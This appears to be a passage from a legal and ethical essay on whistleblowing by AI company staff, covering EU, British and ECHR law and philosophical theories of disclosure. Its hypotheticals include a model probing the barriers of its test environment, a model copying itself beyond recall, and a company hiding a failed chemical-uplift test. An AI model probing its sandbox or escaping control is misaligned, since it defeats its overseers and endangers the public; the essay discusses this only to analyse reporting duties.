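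Article 15 protects a disclosure to the public in two situations. In the first, the employee has already reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting to the company, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time.

If an employee in Dublin reports a breach to the company on 1 March, the company must acknowledge it by 8 March and give feedback by 8 June. If the company does nothing, the employee must still go to the authority before speaking publicly. The authority would have until about 9 September to respond to a report made on 9 June, or until 9 December in a justified case. An employee who went straight to the authority on 1 March could speak publicly from early June, or from September at the latest. Anyone who expects to need the press is therefore better off skipping the company, although the Directive requires member states to encourage internal reports where they can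 work.

The deadlines are clear, but the Directive doesn't define "appropriate action". If an authority replies in time that it has asked the company to review its procedures, the employee has to guess whether a judge would consider that enough.

In the second situation, the employee can go public at once if they reasonably believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. They can also do so if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because the authority is colluding with the company or someone might destroy the evidence. Gitau and colleagues want to add a similar but looser exception to the American bill. Under Article 15, an employee who distrusts only their own managers still has to report to the authority before going public.

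### Article 87 of the AI Act

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to the reporting of infringements of the act and the protection of people who report them.

Article 87 of the EU AI Act, which extends the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act, has applied since 2 August 2026. Most of the act took effect on the same date, two years after it entered into force. The European Commission confirmed the date when it opened the AI Office's reporting tool in November 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The Commission also said that the Directive already covered some AI-related reports, such as those about product safety or personal data. Before August 2026, people who used the tool to make other reports had confidentiality but no automatic protection from retaliation.

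Amendments to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 87 was due to apply, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change Article 87 or its starting date, but it delays the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, until December 2027 or August 2028. For now, employees therefore have fewer breaches to report.

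Under the same amendments, since 2 December 2026 a company may not market an AI system in the EU if the system is intended to produce child sexual abuse material, or if it foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. A worker in the EU who knew what the xAI workers knew about Grok could now report it as an infringement of the AI Act.

The Directive protects a report to the AI Office in the same way as one to a national authority, but it does not cover every concern the office accepts. AIWI notes that the office can assess a concern whether or not anyone has broken the law, so an employee could use the office's reporting tool as intended and still have no claim if the company found out. Someone in San Francisco can also use the tool, but would probably have to rely on American law if dismissed, and SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected disclosures.

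### The evaluator in the EU

Suppose the evaluator does the same job in Dublin and the model is still probing the barriers around its test environment. The Directive would protect the evaluator's report only if the weak barriers breach an EU rule.

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, and to keep the models secure. But it also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. If the exemption covers this test, there may be no infringement. The evaluator doesn't have to be right about this, because the Directive requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the information fell within its scope. A careful reading of the act, preferably with a lawyer's help, could supply those grounds.

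The Directive would not protect the evaluator if the company had done everything the act requires and the danger remained. Nor would it protect an employee who thinks a company is moving recklessly fast while following every rule. Member states may provide broader protection. Since 2022, French law has protected people who report a threat or harm to the general interest, without requiring a breach, so the evaluator would be better protected in France than in a country that adopted only the Directive's minimum.

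### The Strasbourg test

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg can protect an employee's disclosure even if it does not reveal a breach of law. The court, which is separate from the EU, applies the European Convention on Human Rights in 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. Article 10 of the convention protects freedom of expression, and the court has held that governments must sometimes protect that freedom against private employers as well.

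In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the court ruled for an official whom the Prosecutor General's Office had dismissed for leaking letters that suggested political interference in criminal cases. It set out six questions, which the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 10 Whistle-blowing* summarises:

1. Did the person have another effective channel?
2. Was the information authentic, or at least checked as far as possible?
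3. Did the person act in good faith?
4. How strong was the public interest in the information?
5. How much harm did the disclosure do?
6. How severe was the punishment?

The court weighs the answers together. A doctor in Liechtenstein who accused a colleague of killing patients lost because he hadn't properly checked his suspicion, although he had acted in good faith. A British prison officer lost after selling information to a journalist.

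The most important ruling for AI employees is the European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist 14 tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters. The tax arrangements involved were legal. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000, reasoning that the harm to PwC outweighed the value of documents that added little to an earlier leak. The European Court found, by 12 votes to five, that the conviction violated his freedom of expression.

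The court accepted that Halet had no reason to complain to his managers first, because the tax work was the firm's normal, lawful business and they were not going to stop it. In such cases an employee may go straight to an outside channel, including the media if necessary. Many AI employees similarly object to their company's main business, and an internal hotline can't resolve that objection.

The ruling does not protect every such objection. The court ranked the public interest in a disclosure as strongest for illegal conduct, weaker for conduct that is legal but "reprehensible", and weakest for information that merely feeds a public controversy. It also required judges to weigh all the damage a disclosure does, including to third parties and the public, rather than only the employer's losses. An evaluator who gave a reporter enough detail to help someone copy an attack would therefore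 have a weaker case.

Four of the dissenting judges objected that the last category of public interest was so vague that almost anything could fit it, and that neither whistleblowers nor prosecutors could tell in advance what was allowed. They were right about the uncertainty, because an AI researcher can check whether the deadlines in Article 15 have passed but cannot know how judges would weigh a model's risks against a company's secrets years later.

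The case most similar to a safety researcher's involved a chemical factory in Armenia. Voorhoof (2024), in *European Court of Human Rights*, explains that the factory dismissed a senior employee, Ishkhan Aghajanyan, for a newspaper interview about pollution, health and workplace safety. The Armenian courts accepted that he had revealed commercial secrets. The Strasbourg court ruled unanimously for him because the Armenian courts had not examined whether the public interest outweighed his duty of loyalty, what harm the interview had done or whether he had already tried his superiors. The ruling faulted how those courts reached their decision, so it doesn't establish that every such interview is protected. It came in 2024, 14 years after his dismissal.

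In Britain, an employee can't sue a private company directly for violating Article 10, as Rollits' *Case Law Update* points out. They can argue that the violation made their dismissal unfair, but the main protection comes from a British statute.

### The British Act

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added its rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996, matters to AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. It protects workers, including many contractors, who disclose information that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, environmental damage, danger to someone's health or safety, or one of a few other failures. Danger to a single person is enough, even if the employer has broken no law.

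The danger must have occurred, be occurring or be "likely" to occur. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a predicted breach of a legal duty, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. If a tribunal applied that reading to safety, an evaluator who put the chance of a model's harmful escape at 10 per cent might have no protection, however many people the escape could hurt. The evaluator could best argue that an insecure test environment already endangers people, just as a blocked fire exit endangers factory workers before any fire starts. It is uncertain whether a tribunal would accept this argument for a model that has not escaped.

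The conditions become stricter the further the information goes beyond the employer. A worker who tells the employer needs only the reasonable belief described above. To tell a regulator on the government's list, the worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that regulator's remit. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive and the data protection regulator, but a concern that a model might break into other companies' computers fits neither remit well.

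To tell a newspaper, the worker must again believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must meet at least one of three further conditions:

- they have already given the employer or a listed regulator substantially the same information
- they reasonably believe that the employer would punish them for doing so
- no listed regulator covers the matter, and they reasonably believe that the employer would hide or destroy evidence if told

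Going to the press must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. Tribunals consider who received the information, how serious the danger is, whether it continues, and what the employer or regulator did about any earlier report. For an "exceptionally serious" failure, the worker need not meet the three conditions but must still meet the other requirements.

The second condition is easier to meet than its EU equivalent because a reasonable fear of the employer is enough. But a tribunal can still reject a disclosure under the reasonableness test if the worker went to the press too soon.

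Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act voids any agreement, including one that settles a dispute, to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. OpenAI's exit terms therefore could not have stopped a British employee from reporting a danger in a way the act protects. A promise not to criticise the company could still bind someone who wanted only to say that its leaders were untrustworthy. Dismissing a worker for a protected disclosure is automatically unfair, and compensation has no upper limit, which matters to people paid largely in shares.

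Parliament has amended the act without adding anything specific to AI. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list of failures that workers can report. In 2022, Baroness Kramer introduced a private member's bill in the House of Lords that would have replaced the 1998 rules and created an independent Office of the Whistleblower, but it did not become law. Such an office could have helped the evaluator by receiving warnings that fall outside existing regulators' remits.

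### The three systems compared

The table shows whether each system would protect the evaluator after a warning about the test environment, assuming that nothing has got out yet.

| System | Manager | Government body | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | No |
| EU Directive and AI Act | Only with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of EU rules | Only with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of EU rules | Only if Article 15 is also met |
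| British Act | Probably, if someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger | Probably, if a listed regulator covers the matter | Possibly, after an earlier report or in an exceptionally serious case |

California gives the evaluator the clearest protection for telling the Attorney General about a possible catastrophe. The British Act gives more protection for reporting a smaller danger. The Directive best protects a colleague who can identify a broken rule, because it covers outside testers, presumes that mistreatment after a report is retaliation, and permits the disclosure of trade secrets.

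A British AI evaluator whose company ignored an internal warning could take it to a newspaper and, if dismissed for doing so, would have a reasonable chance of winning a claim. An evaluator in Ireland would normally have to report to the authorities first and wait at least three months before going public, unless the danger was imminent or manifest.

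## When going public is morally justified

An employee who knows what the law allows still has to decide whether speaking out is right. An American tester who gives a newspaper proof of a serious danger, for example, has almost no legal protection but may be acting well. Philosophers have mostly assumed that whistleblowing needs a moral defence. According to *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (Boot, 2022), many people regard it as wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, and the debate is about what could outweigh it.

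### Loyalty and the promise to keep secrets

The American philosopher Sissela Bok gave the classic account of the conflict between loyalty and the public interest in 1980. She compared the whistleblower to a player who is neither referee nor coach but tries to stop the game by blowing the whistle on their own team. Bok thought that whistleblowers dissent, break a loyalty, and accuse particular people all at once. As dissenters, they have to get the facts right. They should try less damaging routes before breaking a loyalty, and they owe fairness to the people they accuse. Bok accepted that the public interest can outweigh loyalty, but only when the alternatives have run out.

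The employee has usually also promised to keep the company's secrets. Novakovic's *Corporate whistleblowing* (2023) treats breaking that promise and breaching loyalty as separate wrongs. A person can be right to break a promise and still owe something for it, such as an apology or an attempt to repair the damage. The CFA Institute's *The Responsibility to Lie and the Obligation to Report* (2013) summarises a similar view, in which the whistleblower has two binding duties and must violate one. One of its examples is Jeffrey Wigand, a tobacco researcher who revealed that his industry had concealed research on the harm done by smoke.

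According to EBSCO, the business ethicist Ronald Duska argued in 1985 that nobody can be loyal or disloyal to a company, because the relationship isn't reciprocal and the employer's interest is in profit. The philosopher John Corvino, who challenges the argument in *Loyalty in business?* (2002), breaks it into the premises that loyalty belongs only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice without expectation of reward, and that employment demands no such sacrifice. If Duska is right, an employee who reports a danger isn't being disloyal to the company.

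At-will employment supports Duska's argument against loyalty to companies, because a company that can dismiss people for almost any reason has promised them little and can't reasonably expect much loyalty in return. But people do become attached to organisations for their own sake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* counts even football teams and coffee chains among the possible objects of loyalty. Duska's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what employees owe than as a claim about what they can feel.

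Employees may have more reason to be loyal to an AI company than to an ordinary manufacturer. Some joined because the company said it would make powerful AI safe, and they accepted its secrecy partly for that reason. Their loyalty depends on that purpose, so a company that abandons it can lose its claim to their loyalty. The philosopher Robert Larmer argues that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty, since a loyal person acts in what they have good reason to think is the other's best interest. His argument fits an employee trying to prevent a launch that would lead to injuries and lawsuits, but it fits poorly when an employee objects to the whole business, because someone who wants OpenAI to stop building more capable models isn't trying to help OpenAI succeed.

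Even if Duska is right about loyalty, his argument doesn't cancel the promise of confidentiality. If employment is only an exchange of labour for money, silence is part of what the employee sold. The better reply to the promise is that two parties can't agree to leave a third in danger. A promise to protect training methods binds the employee as long as keeping it harms nobody. It gives way when other people need the information to avoid serious harm, and it carries less weight still if the company extracted it under pressure, as OpenAI did when it gave departing staff seven days to sign.

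Duska's argument also leaves the employee's obligations to colleagues in place. An engineer who did nothing wrong and didn't write the confidentiality agreement may lose a job because of someone else's disclosure.

### De George's conditions

Richard De George, another business ethicist, proposed the conditions that most textbooks still use. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, part of a course for engineers, gives all five:

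1. The organisation, through its product or policy, will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to an immediate superior, explained the objection, and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
3. The employee has exhausted the other internal procedures, or used as many as the danger to others and their own safety make reasonable.
4. The employee has, or can get, evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that their view of the threat is correct.
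5. The employee has good grounds for thinking that disclosure would probably avert the harm, and at a reasonable cost.

De George holds that his first three conditions make going public permissible, and that adding the last two makes it obligatory. Later summaries are stricter about permission. Novakovic includes documented evidence among its conditions, and Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle* includes all five. The difference is large for AI staff, who may know of a danger but be unable to get a document out of the building. De George would permit them to speak without requiring it, while the stricter versions would make speaking wrong.

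De George permits going public only when the harm is real, so an employee who is sincerely mistaken about the danger fails his first condition. Because employees cannot be certain they are right about the danger, a careful one will want good evidence anyway.

Under the fifth condition, employees don't have to ruin themselves when going public would achieve nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* illustrates the personal risk with Tyler Shultz, who in 2015 discovered that the blood-testing company Theranos was deceiving regulators and investors, and reported it to a state regulator. The company's lawyers pursued him and his family, who spent hundreds of thousands of dollars as a result. People don't generally have to make sacrifices of that size for strangers, so on De George's view an employee who expects to be ruined and ignored may stay silent.

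The case of Jeff Morris, who worked at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, shows how much the internal conditions can require. The bank's financial planners were giving elderly customers harmful advice. Novakovic reports that Morris spent five years trying to get the bank and the financial regulator to deal with it before he went to the media in 2013. He did not act hastily, but customers kept losing money during those years. The disclosure led to dismissals and helped to trigger a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. Morris lost his job and his family, and doctors diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder.

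Some evidence suggests that publicity can prevent harm, as the fifth condition requires. *Whose Risks Count* (2026), a study of AI incidents and company disclosures, cites research that found injuries at US mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings. It also cites evidence that AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. In both cases the information was specific and came from a formal process, so the findings are weaker evidence that a single anonymous leak would prevent harm.

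### Davis and complicity

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), the philosopher Michael Davis argued that this standard theory doesn't fit the people we most readily call whistleblowers. He described three mismatches, which he called paradoxes:

- **Burden.** The theory rests on a duty to prevent serious harm when the cost to oneself is small, but whistleblowers usually pay heavily.
- **Missing harm.** Some famous disclosures came too late to prevent the harm they revealed.
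- **Failure.** Whistleblowers seldom succeed in preventing harm, so few of them could have had good reason to expect success.

Davis's main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. Boisjoly opposed the January 1986 launch, which killed seven astronauts. He became known as a whistleblower for his later testimony to the presidential commission, which came too late to prevent their deaths.

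Defenders of the standard theory answer that Davis misreads the theory or the cases. A false official account of why the shuttle exploded could have caused the next accident, so Boisjoly did have a harm to prevent. And as Davis acknowledged, De George claimed that his conditions were enough to justify whistleblowing, not that they were necessary. A fairly simple answer to the paradox of burden is that many whistleblowers go beyond their duty, as many people would say Morris did. The paradox of failure is harder to dismiss, since an employee who waits until success is probable will rarely speak.

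Davis's alternative bases the duty to disclose on the employee's own part in the wrongdoing. On his view, people must reveal what they know if they learned it through their work for an organisation they joined voluntarily, they believe the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and they believe their work will contribute to it unless they speak. Those beliefs must be justified and true, but the employee does not need evidence that would persuade a stranger. Disclosure also does not have to be likely to succeed, because the point is to stop taking part.

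The complicity theory accounts for the feeling many whistleblowers report, that they couldn't live with having helped in the wrongdoing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the theory as covering only current insiders, which leaves out people such as Wigand and Edward Snowden. The theory also gives no duty to an employee who discovers a lethal danger in a department unrelated to their own work. Most people would think this employee should say something, which suggests that the duty can come from preventing harm as well as from complicity.

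### Reporting as part of the job

De George and Davis both treat whistleblowing as a hard moral choice for an individual. The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola treat it as a way for an organisation to correct itself. *Speaking Truth to Power* (Jing, 2023) describes their view of an organisation as a system of connected roles, each of which depends on the others being carried out properly. When one person abuses a role, the whole organisation starts to malfunction, and the members who notice have a duty to report it. On this view, reporting is an ordinary part of the job rather than an act of heroism, and the organisation has to provide channels for it.

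This argument is persuasive when applied to AI safety staff. A company hires an evaluator to find out whether a model is dangerous, so an evaluator who hides a bad result has failed at the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on loyalty makes the related point that some members of an organisation are better placed than others to judge how serious a wrong is and may have a special obligation to act.

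Jing objects that the account assumes organisations are already transparent and wrongdoing in them is rare. It is of little help where wrongdoing is systematic, as Jing thinks it can be in intelligence agencies. The same problem arises at an AI company whose chief executive has ordered the concealment, because the channel for correcting it leads back to the chief executive. More fundamentally, the account doesn't cover an employee who objects to the company's whole business, because every role is working as intended and there is no malfunction to point to.

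Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, treats the unauthorised release of state secrets as a kind of political vigilantism that may still be justified if the whistleblower acts with suitable restraint and exposes information that the public ought to know and deliberate about. Companies don't hold power in the same way as governments. But where a company's choices could put the whole public at risk, her standard fits better than one based only on whether the company is functioning properly.

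### What the professional codes ask

Loui and Miller (2007) note in *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing* that computing professionals have duties to the public, employers, clients and each other. Their professional societies set out these duties in codes. The two best known are those of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, and the IEEE, which represents electrical and electronics engineers, among others.

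Members of the IEEE agree "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The word "might" sets a much lower bar than De George's "will", and the sentence doesn't mention raising the concern with a manager first. Members also agree not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation of the code.

The more detailed ACM (2018) code obliges members to "report any signs of system risks that might result in harm". If leaders don't act, "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle' to reduce potential harm". The code also warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful", and says members should assess the situation carefully before they report.

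The ACM code requires members to protect confidential information unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself. Even then, they should disclose it only to "appropriate authorities", which most naturally means a regulator and doesn't obviously include a newspaper. This exception is still wider than the American trade secret immunity, which requires a suspected violation of law. The code also requires members to disclose a system's limitations and potential problems in full to the appropriate parties, so a company's computer scientists who hide a dangerous test result break the code even if hiding it is legal.

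In its code, the ACM asks for extraordinary care with the risks of machine learning systems, and for frequent reassessment when nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks. But the codes bind only members, many AI researchers belong to neither society, and a code can't get a fired employee their job back. In practice the codes are most useful to employees accused of disloyalty, who can point out that their profession asked for what they did.

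### Why AI pulls the theories apart

In ordinary cases these theories mostly agree. A car company that knows its brakes will fail is doing serious harm, involves its engineers in a wrong, and has a malfunction to correct. The theories diverge on AI, partly because the harm people fear most hasn't happened and might not.

Bok would have found many AI warnings hard to classify. She thought that an alarm must concern a present or imminent threat, and that risks far in the future lack both the urgency and the connection to particular people that would justify accusing anyone. In her example, engineers may sound the alarm over defects in a rapid-transit system that endanger passengers now or will soon, but not over possible problems in a system that is far from being built. Many warnings about AI concern models that don't exist yet. Her reasoning is weaker, however, if the harm is irreversible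 and must be prevented before the system exists. A city can close a badly designed railway, but a company may have no way to recall a model that has copied itself elsewhere or to retract something dangerous it has published.

Another difficulty is that, because of secrecy, outsiders rarely have the evidence that De George's fourth condition requires. *Whose Risks Count* points out that providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. In the United States, the share of large listed companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025, but such statements are often generic. Any proof is in the company's own files. De George requires only that the evidence be accessible, so an employee can meet the condition by telling an investigator which test to ask for, without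 taking a copy.

An engineer who discovers a danger may have helped to create it, which makes no difference on De George's view but is decisive for Davis. Christopher Wylie said that he had come up with the idea of harvesting about 50 million Facebook profiles for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Katyal recounts that Wylie later went public, risking liability for breaking his non-disclosure agreements, and that federal inquiries followed. Most people would say that Wylie had more reason to speak than a journalist who happened to find the same files. Davis's theory explains that intuition well, although it is usually read as excluding people who, like Wylie, have already left the firm.

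Complicity is harder to assign at a frontier AI company, where thousands of people may contribute to one model. A researcher who made training cheaper contributed a little to everything the model does, good and bad. If such indirect contributions count, Davis's duty to disclose falls on almost the whole staff. If only direct contributions count, the duty may not apply to the people who understand the danger best.

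### Two employees

Two hypothetical employees work at different companies. The first, a tester, found that a new model gave untrained people usable help with a dangerous chemical in 12 of 40 attempts. In its published safety report, the company states that the model passed and cites only a later, easier test. The tester has both sets of results, has told a manager and the compliance team, and has heard that the matter is closed. The launch is three weeks away.

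The second, a researcher, has no such document but has concluded after years in the field that the whole industry is building systems faster than it is learning to control them. Jacob Coxon told the New York City Council something similar in 2026.

| View | Tester with documents | Researcher with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| De George | Permitted and probably required, once internal routes are exhausted | Not required, and hard to fit under the first condition |
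| Davis | Required | Required only if the research contributes to a serious wrong that speaking would reveal |
| Ceva and Bocchiola | Required, as part of the job | No duty while the company is working as intended |
| ACM and IEEE codes | Must report the risk, and may need to go further | Free to speak, with honest and realistic claims |

The tester has a strong case for disclosure under every view, and the remaining questions are whom to tell and what to reveal. De George's conditions go straight from the company's internal procedures to the public, without considering regulators. A regulator or attorney general could question or stop the launch while making less information public, so the tester should normally go to one of them first, as European law also usually requires. Three weeks may be too short for an official to act, which would make going to a newspaper easier to justify. In either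 case, the tester should reveal that the model failed and that the company hid it. The tester should withhold the questions put to the model and its answers, because they would help anyone who wanted to make the chemical and the public doesn't need them to judge the company.

The two theories give different answers if the company quietly fixes the model before launch but leaves the false report in place. De George's first condition then fails because there is no longer a serious harm to prevent. Davis would still see a wrong that the tester's work supports, provided the deception is serious enough. Davis seems closer to the truth here, since regulators and customers will also rely on the company's next report. But if an accountant had found the two sets of results by accident, De George's theory would give the better answer, because the accountant can prevent the harm and has no part in causing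 it.

The researcher's case is easier to justify than the table suggests, because De George's conditions are for justifying breaking a confidence, and this researcher isn't breaking one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines whistleblowing as usually involving non-public information, so the researcher may not be a whistleblower. Nobody needs documents to publish an opinion about their own industry. The researcher may owe the employer some loyalty, but a duty never to criticise its whole line of business would be excessive when the company can dismiss them at short notice.

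The researcher does owe the audience honesty about the basis of the opinion. Audiences listen to insiders partly because they assume that insiders have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. A researcher who hints at secret evidence is making a factual claim and should meet the standard for one. The IEEE asks its members to be "honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates based on available data", and the ACM asks them to be open about conflicts of interest, which for this researcher would include shares in a rival company. It would also help if the researcher said what would change their mind.

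If the industry is engaged in a serious wrong, Davis's theory makes the researcher's own daily work a problem, because it contributes to that wrong. Publishing an opinion while continuing the work doesn't end the contribution. Resigning would prevent further contributions, but it may also remove a careful person from a team that needs one. Davis's theory gives that consequence little weight because it is about keeping out of the wrong.

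### Whether a small chance of catastrophe can replace evidence

Both employees may believe that the probability of disaster is low but the disaster would be enormous. De George's conditions ask for harm that will happen, evidence that would convince an outsider, and a disclosure that will probably work. An alternative is to compare expected benefits and costs. Going public would then be justified if

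*p × H × r > C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* its size, *r* the chance that speaking out prevents it, and *C* the cost of speaking out, including the cost to others.

The best argument for the alternative is that De George's conditions can require a disclosure that is expected to save fewer lives but not one that is expected to save more. Suppose that a launch has a 1 per cent chance of causing 10,000 deaths, and that disclosure has a one in five chance of preventing them. Speaking out saves 20 lives on average (0.01 × 10,000 × 0.2). Suppose also that a machine will certainly kill five people, and that disclosure will certainly stop it. De George would oblige an employee to speak in the second case, if the sacrifice is reasonable, but not in the first.

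Waiting for proof is also a poor rule when the proof would be the disaster itself. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had seen damage to the rocket seals on earlier flights and feared that cold weather would make it worse, but they couldn't prove that the seals would fail. The managers went ahead, in effect treating the lack of proof as proof that the launch was safe.

The best argument on the other side is that estimates of *p* are unreliable when *p* is very small. Suppose someone believes there is a one in a million chance that a model will kill all eight billion people, and that disclosure has a 1 per cent chance of preventing it. The formula gives 80 lives, enough to outweigh many broken promises. But nobody can tell by introspection whether a chance is one in a million or one in a billion, and at one in a billion the figure falls to 0.08. When the harm is large enough,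 the formula would justify almost any disclosure by anyone sufficiently worried, including the irreversible release of secrets that are dangerous in themselves.

The problem grows with the number of people who could act alone. If 100 employees each independently have a 2 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that they must publish something dangerous, the chance that at least one does so is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98^100). Colleagues share information and often make the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be lower. Even so, a rule that lets the most alarmed person decide will produce more false alarms than that person expects. De George's demand for evidence that would convince an impartial observer helps guard against this, because the employee must consider whether anyone else would reach the same conclusion.

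The two arguments address different conditions, and both largely succeed. A vast harm doesn't have to be likely to justify going public, and its size can lower the required chance of success, but the employee still needs evidence of how large the risk is. The engineers' record of damaged seals would have been enough to justify a warning, even though it didn't prove that the shuttle would explode. An AI evaluator could use test failures, near misses or logs of a model probing its barriers in the same way. Without such evidence, an employee may still argue in public that the risk is too high, but has no good case for breaking a confidence to do it.

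An evaluator who has spent months with a model may have good reason to distrust it but no single result that shows why. The sensible course is to ask colleagues, or outside experts through a service such as AIWI's, to estimate the risk before they hear the evaluator's own estimate. If several people who know such systems independently reach a similar figure, an impartial observer has some evidence to weigh. If they don't, the evaluator learns that the fear may be mistaken before acting on it has harmed anyone.

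## Harms that disclosure can do

Going public can harm people other than the employee, including colleagues, investors and the public the employee wants to protect. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued this in June 2024, in a reply to the Right to Warn signatories that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #8*. Achiam agreed that whistleblower protection has to exist in some form. But he thought the letter would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right, which he called "obviously crazy".

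### Security

Achiam warned that such disclosures can be "outright dangerous", even when well intentioned. A detailed account of how a model gets past its safeguards could help someone trying to make it do so, and details of training methods could help rival firms and hostile governments. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to hire him for an AI start-up, and the two were often in touch. The engineer is accused of spying rather than whistleblowing, but the case suggests how much outsiders want the information AI staff have.

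Most warnings don't need to explain how to make a model misbehave. The public can learn that a company shortened its tests, or that a model failed one, without those details. An employee who has to disclose them can usually do so in confidence to an official.

Silence can also damage security. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that staff had been warning its leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information with relative ease. For example, anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and in August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to that work. The people who spoke to reporters revealed a weakness,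 but by then staff had raised it internally for years and the company had begun to fix it.

The hardest cases are those in which the secret itself is dangerous. OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026). The company suspected them of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three said they had raised concerns inside the company about new designs that could speed up progress while making models harder to understand or control. OpenAI denies dismissing them for raising those concerns. The three say the company never told them in writing what information they had mishandled.

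It is difficult to explain what is wrong with an AI system's design without describing it, and a rival would pay a great deal for the description. Confidential review may not remove this risk. Anthropic has agreed to give staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems, but it excludes model architectures because it thinks they are likely to leak.

The security objection is therefore a decisive reason not to publish methods or working instructions, but a weak reason not to report that a danger exists, except in the few cases where nobody can explain the danger without revealing the method.

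### Trade secrets and investment

Suppose a company spends $100 million on research and finds a way to cut the cost of training a model from $1 billion to $800 million. While the method stays secret, the company saves $200 million per model and its rivals don't. If an employee publishes the method, the company keeps the saving but loses its advantage, because its rivals can use the method without paying for the research. A company that expects this to happen has less reason to fund the research. Courts can't make rivals forget the method once it is published, so the law has to discourage the disclosure in advance.

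In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court gave two purposes for trade secret law: to encourage invention and to maintain standards of commercial ethics. Both are reasons to protect a training method, but neither is much of a reason to protect a failed safety test that a company has hidden from its customers. The hidden result also has value, since customers might pay less if they knew about it, but that value comes from misleading them.

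Investors seem to tolerate public warnings. After more than two years of public resignations, leaks and open letters, OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning stock market listings that would make them among the world's most valuable companies, according to NDTV. This is weak evidence about what would happen if someone published a core training method, because the well-known warnings didn't disclose one. Rivals can also copy a model without an employee's help. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek allegedly trained a competing model on data from ChatGPT.

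Mowshowitz thought the letter's fourth principle, which would forbid retaliation against people who publish confidential information after other processes have failed, would do more harm than good if companies fully adopted it. But he distinguished between firing such people, taking away their equity and suing them for damages, and thought it reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue or blacklist anyone for sounding the alarm. Companies could then still fire people they no longer trusted with their secrets. This compromise looks sensible, but many employees would still be afraid to speak because dismissal alone would cost them their unvested shares.

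### Candour inside the company

Achiam's other argument was about trust. He said AI companies had an unwritten bargain with their staff, who could talk publicly about AI risks as much as they liked, with their leaders' support, provided they never shared confidential information. He told the signatories that product teams would stop inviting them to meetings if they announced that they might block a launch or criticise it later.

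Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. She said colleagues had sought out her ethical concerns about launches, even though they knew she might cause delays, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience addresses only part of the objection, because she raised those concerns inside the company. A product manager may welcome that and still dread an account of the same meeting in a newspaper.

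People who assess AI companies from outside also depend on this trust. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded METR, wrote that the threat to her equity had probably never influenced her, but that having signed an agreement probably had. She wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

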